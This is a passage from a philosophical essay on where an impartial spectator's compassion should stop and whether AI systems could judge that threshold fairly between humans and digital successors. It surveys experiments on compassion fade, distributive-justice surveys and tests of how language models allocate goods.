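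Tomczak (2023) goes further in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, suggesting that an AI tool could itself serve as Smith's spectator, with more knowledge and less bias than the voice we consult within ourselves. Queloz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, sees problems both for advisers that adapt to each user and for advisers that serve everyone, because of what he calls the asystematicity of truth, roughly the idea that truths need not all fit into one system. If he is right, an AI that made our moral views more consistent could also make them less accurate. Crisp's own view leaves room for this problem, since he gives no rule for combining lifetime and present welfare. An AI could easily supply one, but there might be no correct rule to find.

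Suppose an AI did know better than we do where compassion should stop. Sreenivasen (2023) argues that when someone else knows the right thing for you to do and you don't, you may accept their advice and often should. But it is hard to find out who knows. A biopsy can show whether an AI's diagnosis was right, but nothing will later show whether 60 was the right threshold. This favours the more cautious position of *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), which treats an AI's output as one reason to weigh along with others, not as a replacement for human judgement.

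Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* objects to the whole project on Smith's behalf, arguing that we acquire an inner spectator through our dealings with other people and that nobody else can do our moral work for us. That is a good reason not to ask an AI whether to apologise to a friend. The objection is weaker when humans and successors have to divide resources between them, because they need a fair answer more than they need practice at moral judgment. But humans who always relied on an AI for such answers might eventually be unable to tell when it was wrong.

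### Judging one's own cause

Frazer (2016) points out in *Natural and Artificial Impartiality* that people who take part in a scheme of cooperation are always biased about how to run it, so they have to imagine an impartial point of view. His standard example is Rawls's original position, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Successors would be participants in this sense if they had to decide how much to leave to humans. So would humans, who have their own reasons to think they need more.

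It isn't obvious which line would suit successors best. If humans in bare comfort, at 50, were the only beings near the line, successors would gain by putting it at 40, because they could then keep the resources that would let humans govern themselves. But if billions of digital minds lived for only a week each, an AI that sided with those minds would favor a high line, and flourishing humans would be among those who had to give up resources.

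An AI that felt nothing would have no welfare and so nothing to gain from any verdict, but it could still be biased towards AIs, humans or the company that built it. It might also be unable to feel compassion. An AI that could suffer might be able to feel compassion, but its own life could then be affected by where it set the limit of priority for the badly off.

Human courts face a milder version of this problem and handle it by appointing a judge who has feelings but no stake in the case. Humans and successors could try something similar by guaranteeing a sentient AI the same future whatever it decided. The AI might still sympathise more readily with beings like itself, as humans do. But no human would be a better candidate, since every human would either benefit from a high line or have friends and descendants who would.

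### Compassion that someone has trained

An AI's concern for the badly off would depend partly on its developers. According to *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), language models reflect the priorities in their training data and in the methods developers use to make them safe. One such method, in which people rate a model's answers, may encourage it to reassure users, hedge and avoid harm. The paper also cites Sachdeva and van Nuenen, who found that each model is fairly consistent in its judgments about everyday dilemmas, but that models agree little with one another. Consistency is therefore not enough to make an AI a good adviser, because two consistent models can contradict each other.

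Human compassion has a doubtful history too, because evolution and upbringing shaped it and neither was aimed at justice. But humans have varied upbringings and can point out one another's blind spots. Kawall regards such conversation as one of the best ways to find out how an ideal observer would react, because people often can't see their own prejudices. A developer, however, can give every copy of a model the same disposition. Asking many copies where compassion stops is then more like asking one adviser repeatedly than asking many advisers.

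Suppose a company trains a model to give special concern to everyone below 60 and to nobody above. If the model's output then puts the limit of compassion at 60, we learn only what the company decided. Giubilini and Savulescu discuss a similar difficulty, the bootstrapping problem, in which we check an AI adviser's answers against the same values we gave it. They reply that some of its answers would surprise us and make us think again. This is a fair reply when the adviser works out the consequences of our values, but it doesn't help if the threshold was among its instructions.

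The company could leave the threshold out, train the model only on cases where nearly everyone agrees, and see where its concern stopped. But such cases, like the one about pain and chocolates, don't settle whether priority has an upper limit. A model could give the accepted answer in all of them whether its special concern stopped at 40, at 80, or not at all. Where it stopped might depend on accidents of its training.

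### Whether a spectator has to feel anything

Compassion, as the theory defines it, is a pattern of weighting, so a spreadsheet could apply it, given a threshold, a set of weights and everyone's level of welfare. Firth's observer does not need emotions either, although the philosopher Richard Brandt took her reaction to be a feeling of approval.

Giubilini and Savulescu say that their adviser would have no compassion but would do much of what emotions do for us. Emotions are a quick substitute for calculations we have no time to make, and they draw our attention to things that matter, such as a person in distress. They argue that software could do both, and with less prejudice. It could even advise a user that compassion was the right response to someone's suffering. They accept that emotions also move people to act, and that on some theories people cannot endorse a moral verdict without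 them.

Someone still has to put the numbers in the spreadsheet. Piper thinks that understanding what another person feels involves feeling something similar, and that words such as "grief" and "starvation" are empty to anyone who doesn't. But an AI without feelings could learn from human testimony that torture is far worse than a migraine, just as a doctor who has never had a kidney stone learns how much one hurts. That would be enough for an adviser, which only has to predict the spectator's reactions. Testimony helps less with kinds of life that nobody has yet lived or described.

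The threshold is harder to obtain in this way. Crisp puts it at the point where compassion ends, and an AI that felt no compassion would have no such point. It could use a threshold supplied by its developers, but then we would learn nothing new. It could also predict where human compassion would stop after correction for partiality, which would make it an adviser about humans. An AI that did feel compassion would have its own stopping point, but we would need a reason to think its feelings were a better guide than ours.

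People dispute whether any AI feels anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes a sceptical view of what a model's good answers to moral questions can show. We can't tell from the answers alone whether the model understands the problem and cares about the people in it or is reproducing patterns from its training data. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) takes no position on whether AIs have feelings but objects to how people dismiss what AIs say about their own feelings. We treat an AI as an informant when it tells us about facts or explains its reasoning, but not when it describes its inner states, which is exactly where believing it would give us obligations.

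A sceptic can answer that we have independent ways to check many factual claims, and that a system trained on human writing would talk about feelings whether or not it had any. Piper similarly argues that a person's words and deeds can't prove they have empathy, because a clever manipulator can imitate it. We usually trust one another anyway, partly because other people have bodies and brains like our own. That reason doesn't apply to an AI, but this isn't evidence that an AI feels nothing.

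### If humans and AIs drew different lines

Suppose most humans put the threshold at 60 and most AIs put it at 40. Suppose also that the choice is again between giving self-government to humans in bare comfort, which would raise them from 50 to 70, and giving 21 units to each of an equal number of successors.

Some of the disagreement might be about facts. The AIs might have found that people who try self-government usually ask to go back to being looked after, and they could show humans the evidence. But humans and AIs could agree on all the facts and still disagree about where concern should end. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) asks whether an advanced AI could make true moral judgements, and how its judgements might differ from ours. Some of the philosophers it discusses trace our moral knowledge to evolved emotions. If they are right, an AI without those emotions would lack our way of finding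 out where concern should end, though it might also lack the moral mistakes that evolution gave us.

People could test a digital judge for bias by describing two beings at 50, one human and one digital, and asking which should have priority, first without saying which is which and then with the labels attached. A judge that gave priority to the digital mind only when it could see the labels would be favouring its own kind. Humans should take the same test. A verdict against the interests of the side that reaches it also deserves extra attention, so if successors told humans that the line was at 70, humans would have good reason to listen.

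Passing these tests would not show that a judge had put the line in the right place. Crisp and Cholewa disagree about whether ten Rich people have any special claim to fine wine, even though neither has a stake in who drinks it.

One response to a disagreement that nobody can resolve is to allow that either side may be right. Suppose a unit of welfare below the line counts five times as much as a unit above it. If the line is at 60, raising a human from 50 to 70 is worth 10 × 5 + 10 = 60. If the line is at 40, the same change is worth 20. A successor's gain of 21 is worth 21 either way. Humans should then come first if the chance that the line is at 60 is above 2.5 per cent. If each successor stood to gain 40 units, that chance would have to be above 50 per cent.

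Absolute priority rules out this kind of compromise. If everyone agrees that successors are above the line, any chance that humans are below it decides the matter in humans' favour, because no gain for successors can outweigh even a small chance of a non-trivial benefit to someone below the line. By the same reasoning, a one-in-a-million chance that the line is at 85 would give absolute priority to flourishing humans at 80. This gives slight doubts far too much influence, which is another reason to prefer finite weights.

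Humans and successors might instead agree on a judge, as the two sides in a commercial dispute agree on an arbitrator. They could choose a panel of humans and AIs from different developers. An arbitrator's authority comes from the consent of both sides and from rules that let them challenge a verdict, and superior knowledge cannot replace either. Humans would have particular reason to insist on a right to reopen the question, because successors who gave up resources by mistake could take them back the following year, whereas humans who had not governed themselves for several generations might no longer know how.

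If the AIs persuaded most humans that the line was at 40, that would not show that it was. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An AI that persuasive might win people over to either 40 or 60, depending on which it argued for. Human distrust of AI is no better a guide to where the line is. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports four studies with more than 2,600 participants, in which people trusted human advisers more than artificial ones even when both gave the same advice. At least some of the distrust therefore had nothing to do with whether the advice was right. People could guard against this prejudice by reading the case for each line without knowing whether a human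 or an AI had written it, but the more skilful writer would still have an advantage.

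## What studies show about compassion in people and in AI systems

To advise on where an impartial spectator's compassion would stop, an AI would need good evidence about human compassion, including where it stops now and what distorts it. Psychologists have studied some of the distortions. Economists and philosophers have asked people how to divide income, wages and housing, and other researchers have tested how AI systems comfort people and distribute goods. These studies mostly measure money or feelings rather than welfare, so they provide only indirect evidence about Crisp's threshold.

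### One child or eight

In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) tested whether compassion weakens as the number of people in need grows. In their first experiment, 208 Swedish students read about a seven-year-old girl facing hunger, a nine-year-old boy facing hunger, or both. The students could say they would give up to 70 kronor, and on average they offered 37.7 to one child and 26.3 to the pair. When 168 other students had real money to give away, the averages were 24.5 and 21.5, a difference significant only on a one-sided test. In a third experiment, 107 students gave an average of 24.9 kronor to one child, 23.4 to two and 21.3 to eight, or less than 3 kronor per child in the group of eight. Sensors on the students' cheeks also recorded less activity in a smiling muscle when there was more than one child.

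Psychologists disagree about why people feel less compassion for many people than for one. Cameron and Payne (2011), in *Escaping Affect*, argue that people suppress their feelings because they expect the needs of a large group to overwhelm them. Västfjäll and colleagues think it is hard to give several people the attention we give to one. They found that the loss of warm feelings predicted how much people gave, but distress did not. In another experiment, they showed students a single photograph of eight children described as a family. Students said they would give 32.1 kronor to the family, compared with 20.0 for eight unrelated children and 31.8 for one child. The experiment had only 131 students, divided among five versions.

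Some related findings have not held up well. In a well-known 2007 paper, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic studied the tendency to give more to a named person than to victims described by statistics. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated experiments, lists one attempt to reproduce the result, by Maier and colleagues in 2024. It found practically no effect. Attempts to reproduce the difference in giving between one victim and many have had mixed results.

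Even if compassion does fade as the number of people in need grows, we can't use these experiments to locate the threshold, because every child in them was desperately poor and would fall below any threshold a sufficientarian might set. But the fading would be a fault that Crisp has to remove from ordinary compassion, along with partiality. The number of people matters below his threshold, so his spectator's compassion can't fade when a second child is added.

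It also gives us a reason to distrust some intuitions about people who are better off. If we feel little for ten billion humans living in bare comfort, their number might explain this just as well as their comfort does. The Beverly Hills case has a similar weakness, since it compares ten people with ten thousand.

### Lines that experimenters supply

In another group of experiments, pioneered by Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) in *Choosing Justice*, people choose a rule for a whole society. Allard and Cova, in *Equality Beyond Needs-Satisfaction*, review experiments from 1987 to 2003, most of which offered four rules: maximise income, maximise income above a guaranteed floor, divide equally, or make the worst-off as well off as possible. People consistently liked the rule with a floor. But Allard and Cova point out that it appeals both to people who want everyone to have enough and to people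 who want a compromise between equality and total income. A floor also costs money, so people might set it at the level they think a society can afford, even if their concern for the poor extends further.

*Needs as reference points* (Weiss, Bauer and Traub, 2017) came closer to measuring how concern changes as people become better off. Its 116 participants, nearly all students in Hamburg, imagined a new village in which every household would get the same amount of housing, somewhere between 0 and 2,000 units. One group, told that 1,000 units was just enough for a decent life in close quarters, rated how just each amount would be, from 0 to 100 per cent. The group's average rating jumped from about 27 per cent at 800 units to about 70 per cent at 1,000, and then rose more slowly.

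The ratings kept rising above the line, but Crisp can accept this, because his spectator remains benevolent towards people who have enough. The pattern below the line is harder for him and for prioritarians to explain. The first 200 units raised the rating less than the last 200 before the line, although both views hold that a unit matters most when it goes to whoever has least.

The other group heard nothing about what a household needed, and their ratings rose in almost a straight line from 0 to 2,000. So people readily use a threshold that someone gives them, but this group showed no sign of having their own. That fits Arneson's doubt that anyone can pick out a level as "enough". It isn't conclusive, because people who had heard only of "units" might have had a minimum in mind without knowing where to put it on the scale.

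Every household in the first study got the same amount, so it couldn't show whom people would put first. In a second study, with 117 participants, four households got different amounts. When all four were below the line, participants rated the more equal divisions as more just. When all four were above it, knowing about the line made no detectable difference to the ratings. If people stopped caring about inequality once everyone had enough, participants who knew that everyone had enough should have found unequal divisions more acceptable. But the line was low, and Crisp could say that people just above it were still badly off.

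Allard and Cova tested a much higher level. They described a society in which $200 a month covered everyone's needs and the best-paid quarter earned 25 times the minimum wage. When the minimum was $1,000 a month, 46 per cent of participants wanted to raise it at the expense of people who earned more. When it was $3,000, or fifteen times what anyone needed, 39 per cent did. The difference could easily be chance, because only 176 Americans remained after the researchers excluded those who failed comprehension checks.

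Many people therefore still favour the lowest paid even when the lowest paid are comfortable. But an extra $150 a month probably does more good for someone on $3,000 than for someone on $75,000, so a utilitarian would favour the transfer too. Those who opposed it may have thought the high earners deserved their pay, since the description said that income almost always matched ability and effort. We therefore can't tell from either answer what a person thinks about priority when the two benefits are equal.

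In *Reflective equilibrium in practice and model selection*, Inoue, Shimizu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,707 people in Japan using a version of the Beverly Hills case. Each respondent compared two imaginary two-person societies with the same total income, one equal and one unequal. Dashed lines marked 2.5 million yen a year as enough for a "barely healthy and cultured life" and 4 million as enough for a healthy and cultured one. When both people in both societies had more than 4 million yen, more respondents preferred the unequal society than the equal one.

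This is weaker support for Crisp than it seems, because his view gives nobody a reason to *prefer* inequality. He would be indifferent if income stood for welfare, and would lean towards equality if it stood only for money. Perhaps some respondents imagined being the richer person, since the question asked which set of incomes they preferred and did not mention justice.

Across all ten pairs of societies in the survey, a statistical model based on priority fitted the answers slightly better than one based on the two lines, though neither explained much of the variation. Respondents' odds of leaning further towards equality were about a third higher when the unequal society had one person on each side of the upper line. At the lower line the increase was about an eighth and could have been due to chance. The larger increase at the upper line suggests that concern extends beyond subsistence,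 although that line, 4 million yen, was also the average Japanese income, and people may have been responding to that.

*Basic Needs Satisfaction as a Fundamental Distributive Principle* (Dohmen, Meyer and Walkowitz, 2026) reports experiments with real money on 446 people in Germany and Georgia. Participants read how much a person needed to live on, then each chose among three ways of paying a group of five that included the participant. In one choice, a person needed 630, and the two poorest people would get 430 and 280, 530 and 180, or 730 and 180. The third option leaves the smallest total shortfall, 450 instead of 550, but gives the poorest person 100 less than the first option does. Over five such choices, 34 per cent of participants picked the option with the smallest shortfall at least once, and 9 per cent did so consistently.

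The smaller figure is the better evidence, because someone choosing at random would pick that option at least once 87 per cent of the time, but all five times less than half a per cent of the time. So a minority seems to care about meeting needs as such, even if that leaves the very poorest somewhat worse off. However, these participants were not impartial, because their own pay varied with the choice. Once again, the experimenters had also told them where the line was.

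Participants also tended to reduce the total shortfall rather than the number of people below the line. That counts a little against views like Zameska's, which give special importance to getting people above it.

### Replies that people find compassionate

People often judge an AI's words to be more compassionate than a human's. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 participants read accounts of emotional experiences and compared replies from an AI with replies from people. Participants preferred the AI's replies and rated them as more compassionate, even when the human writers were trained crisis responders, partly because they thought the AI's replies conveyed more understanding, validation and care.

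The AI kept its lead when participants knew who had written each reply. This is a little surprising, because University of Kent research found that people trust human moral advisers more than AI ones even when the advice is the same. But comforting someone is a different task from advising them, and an AI can keep its lead even if its ratings fall once people learn the source. The participants were also onlookers, and a person in distress might care more than an onlooker does about whether the writer of a reply felt anything.

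A reply can sound compassionate without coming from any feeling or giving the badly off extra weight. If a system wrote equally warm replies to a starving person and to a millionaire whose wine had spoiled, people might rate both highly, but its apparent compassion would not stop at any level of welfare. To learn about a threshold from such replies, researchers would have to vary how good the recipients' lives were and see whether the warmth declined. Even then, the system might only have learned what people like to hear. Its choices when it can help only one person would be better evidence.

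### How language models divide goods

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) had 20 language models assign tasks to the members of a simulated community. Giving more work to the most productive members raised the return on investment but made the distribution less equal. Most models favored productivity and accepted severe inequality. Limiting the length of the answers or framing the problem to apply social pressure also changed their choices.

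The researchers call the models' approach utilitarian, although the models favoured output rather than welfare. They measured fairness with the Gini coefficient, which can't detect a threshold above which people stop getting priority. It depends only on people's relative shares, so it would stay the same if everyone became ten times richer. A model that stopped favouring the worse off once they had enough could get the same score as one that had never favoured them.

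Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested models against several ideas of fairness, including equitability (everyone values their own share equally), envy-freeness (nobody would rather have someone else's share) and maximin (the worst-off person is as well off as possible). The models' divisions did not match what people prefer, and the models failed to use money to even out unequal shares. Some did very differently when they could choose a division from a menu instead of producing their own. If the format of a question can change a model's answer that much, a single answer about who has enough is weak evidence of a settled view.

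Crisp's spectator also can't favour any kind of being. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) describes tests of 17 models on statements that discriminate against animals. The models condemned using animals for meat 28 per cent of the time and for fur 49 per cent of the time. The animals might suffer about as much in both cases, so the gap probably reflects what people think of meat and fur more than how badly off the animals are. A defender of the models could reply that food benefits humans more than fur does.

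The models also differed, with one condemning such treatment 53.1 per cent of the time and OpenAI's o3-mini only 22.8 per cent. These models are now well behind the best ones, and newer models may judge differently. The tests covered only animals, so they don't show whether a model would favour digital minds over humans.

### An experiment that would look for the threshold

None of these studies looks for the level at which priority stops by varying how good a person's life is. An experiment that did so would describe pairs of strangers by their health, friendships, work, freedom and pleasures, but not their money. It would also omit any line marked "enough", since Weiss and colleagues' participants responded so strongly to one. Participants would first score each life from 0 to 100, so that the experimenters could use participants' own judgements of who was well off.

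In each pair, one person would be ten points better off than the other, and neither would deserve the difference. The participant could give a small benefit to one of them. The experimenters would then increase the better-off person's benefit until the participant switched to that person. The table shows how many times larger than the worse-off person's benefit it would have to be on four views. On the priority view used here, a unit's importance halves whenever welfare doubles. The Compassion Principle has a threshold of 60 and uses Crisp's scale below it. On the fading view, a unit counts five times as much at 0 as at 60 or above.

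| Levels of the two people | Priority view | Compassion Principle | Priority that fades | Comparative fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 2.00 | 1.12 | 1.18 | Above 1 |
| 40 and 50 | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.40 | The same as for 10 and 20 |
| 55 and 65 | 1.18 | No benefit is large enough | 1.33 | The same again |
| 80 and 90 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | The same again |

The last column assumes that only the size of the gap matters to fairness. In the bottom row, the experimenters could offer one unit to the person at 80 or 1.05 units to the person at 90. A prioritarian with these weights would still help the person at 80. Someone who followed Crisp and, above the threshold, cared only about total welfare would give the larger benefit to the person at 90.

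The experimenters would have to examine each participant's answers separately. If one person's special concern ended abruptly at 40, another's at 55 and another's at 70, the average would decline gradually and look like evidence that priority fades. The experimenters would also need to check that participants saw the two benefits as equally large.

Participants could also rate how much compassion they felt for each person before choosing. Crisp's argument predicts that compassion and priority will end at about the same level. Temkin's example of his daughters predicts that people will keep putting the worse-off person first after they stop feeling compassion for her. If Temkin is right, even a perfect measurement of where compassion stops would not show where priority stops. If Crisp is right about ordinary people, he must still answer Benbaji's charge of circularity.

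Once researchers had a stopping point for pairs of individuals, they could test what changes it. They could replace each person with a thousand people at the same level, to check for fading compassion. They could also add that billions of successors elsewhere were living at 1,000. If people who had stopped at 60 then stopped at 90, their idea of enough would depend on how others were doing, which Crisp's fixed threshold does not allow. Researchers could also describe one of the two individuals as a dog or a digital mind with the same welfare, to test whether the threshold is the same for every being.

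Researchers could ask language models the same questions, but they would need many more versions of each. They would have to change the wording, reverse the order of the two beings, and ask the model both to choose from a menu and to describe a division in its own words. If a model stopped giving priority at 60 in one version and at 80 in another, neither figure would be much use to humans and successors who had asked it where priority should end.
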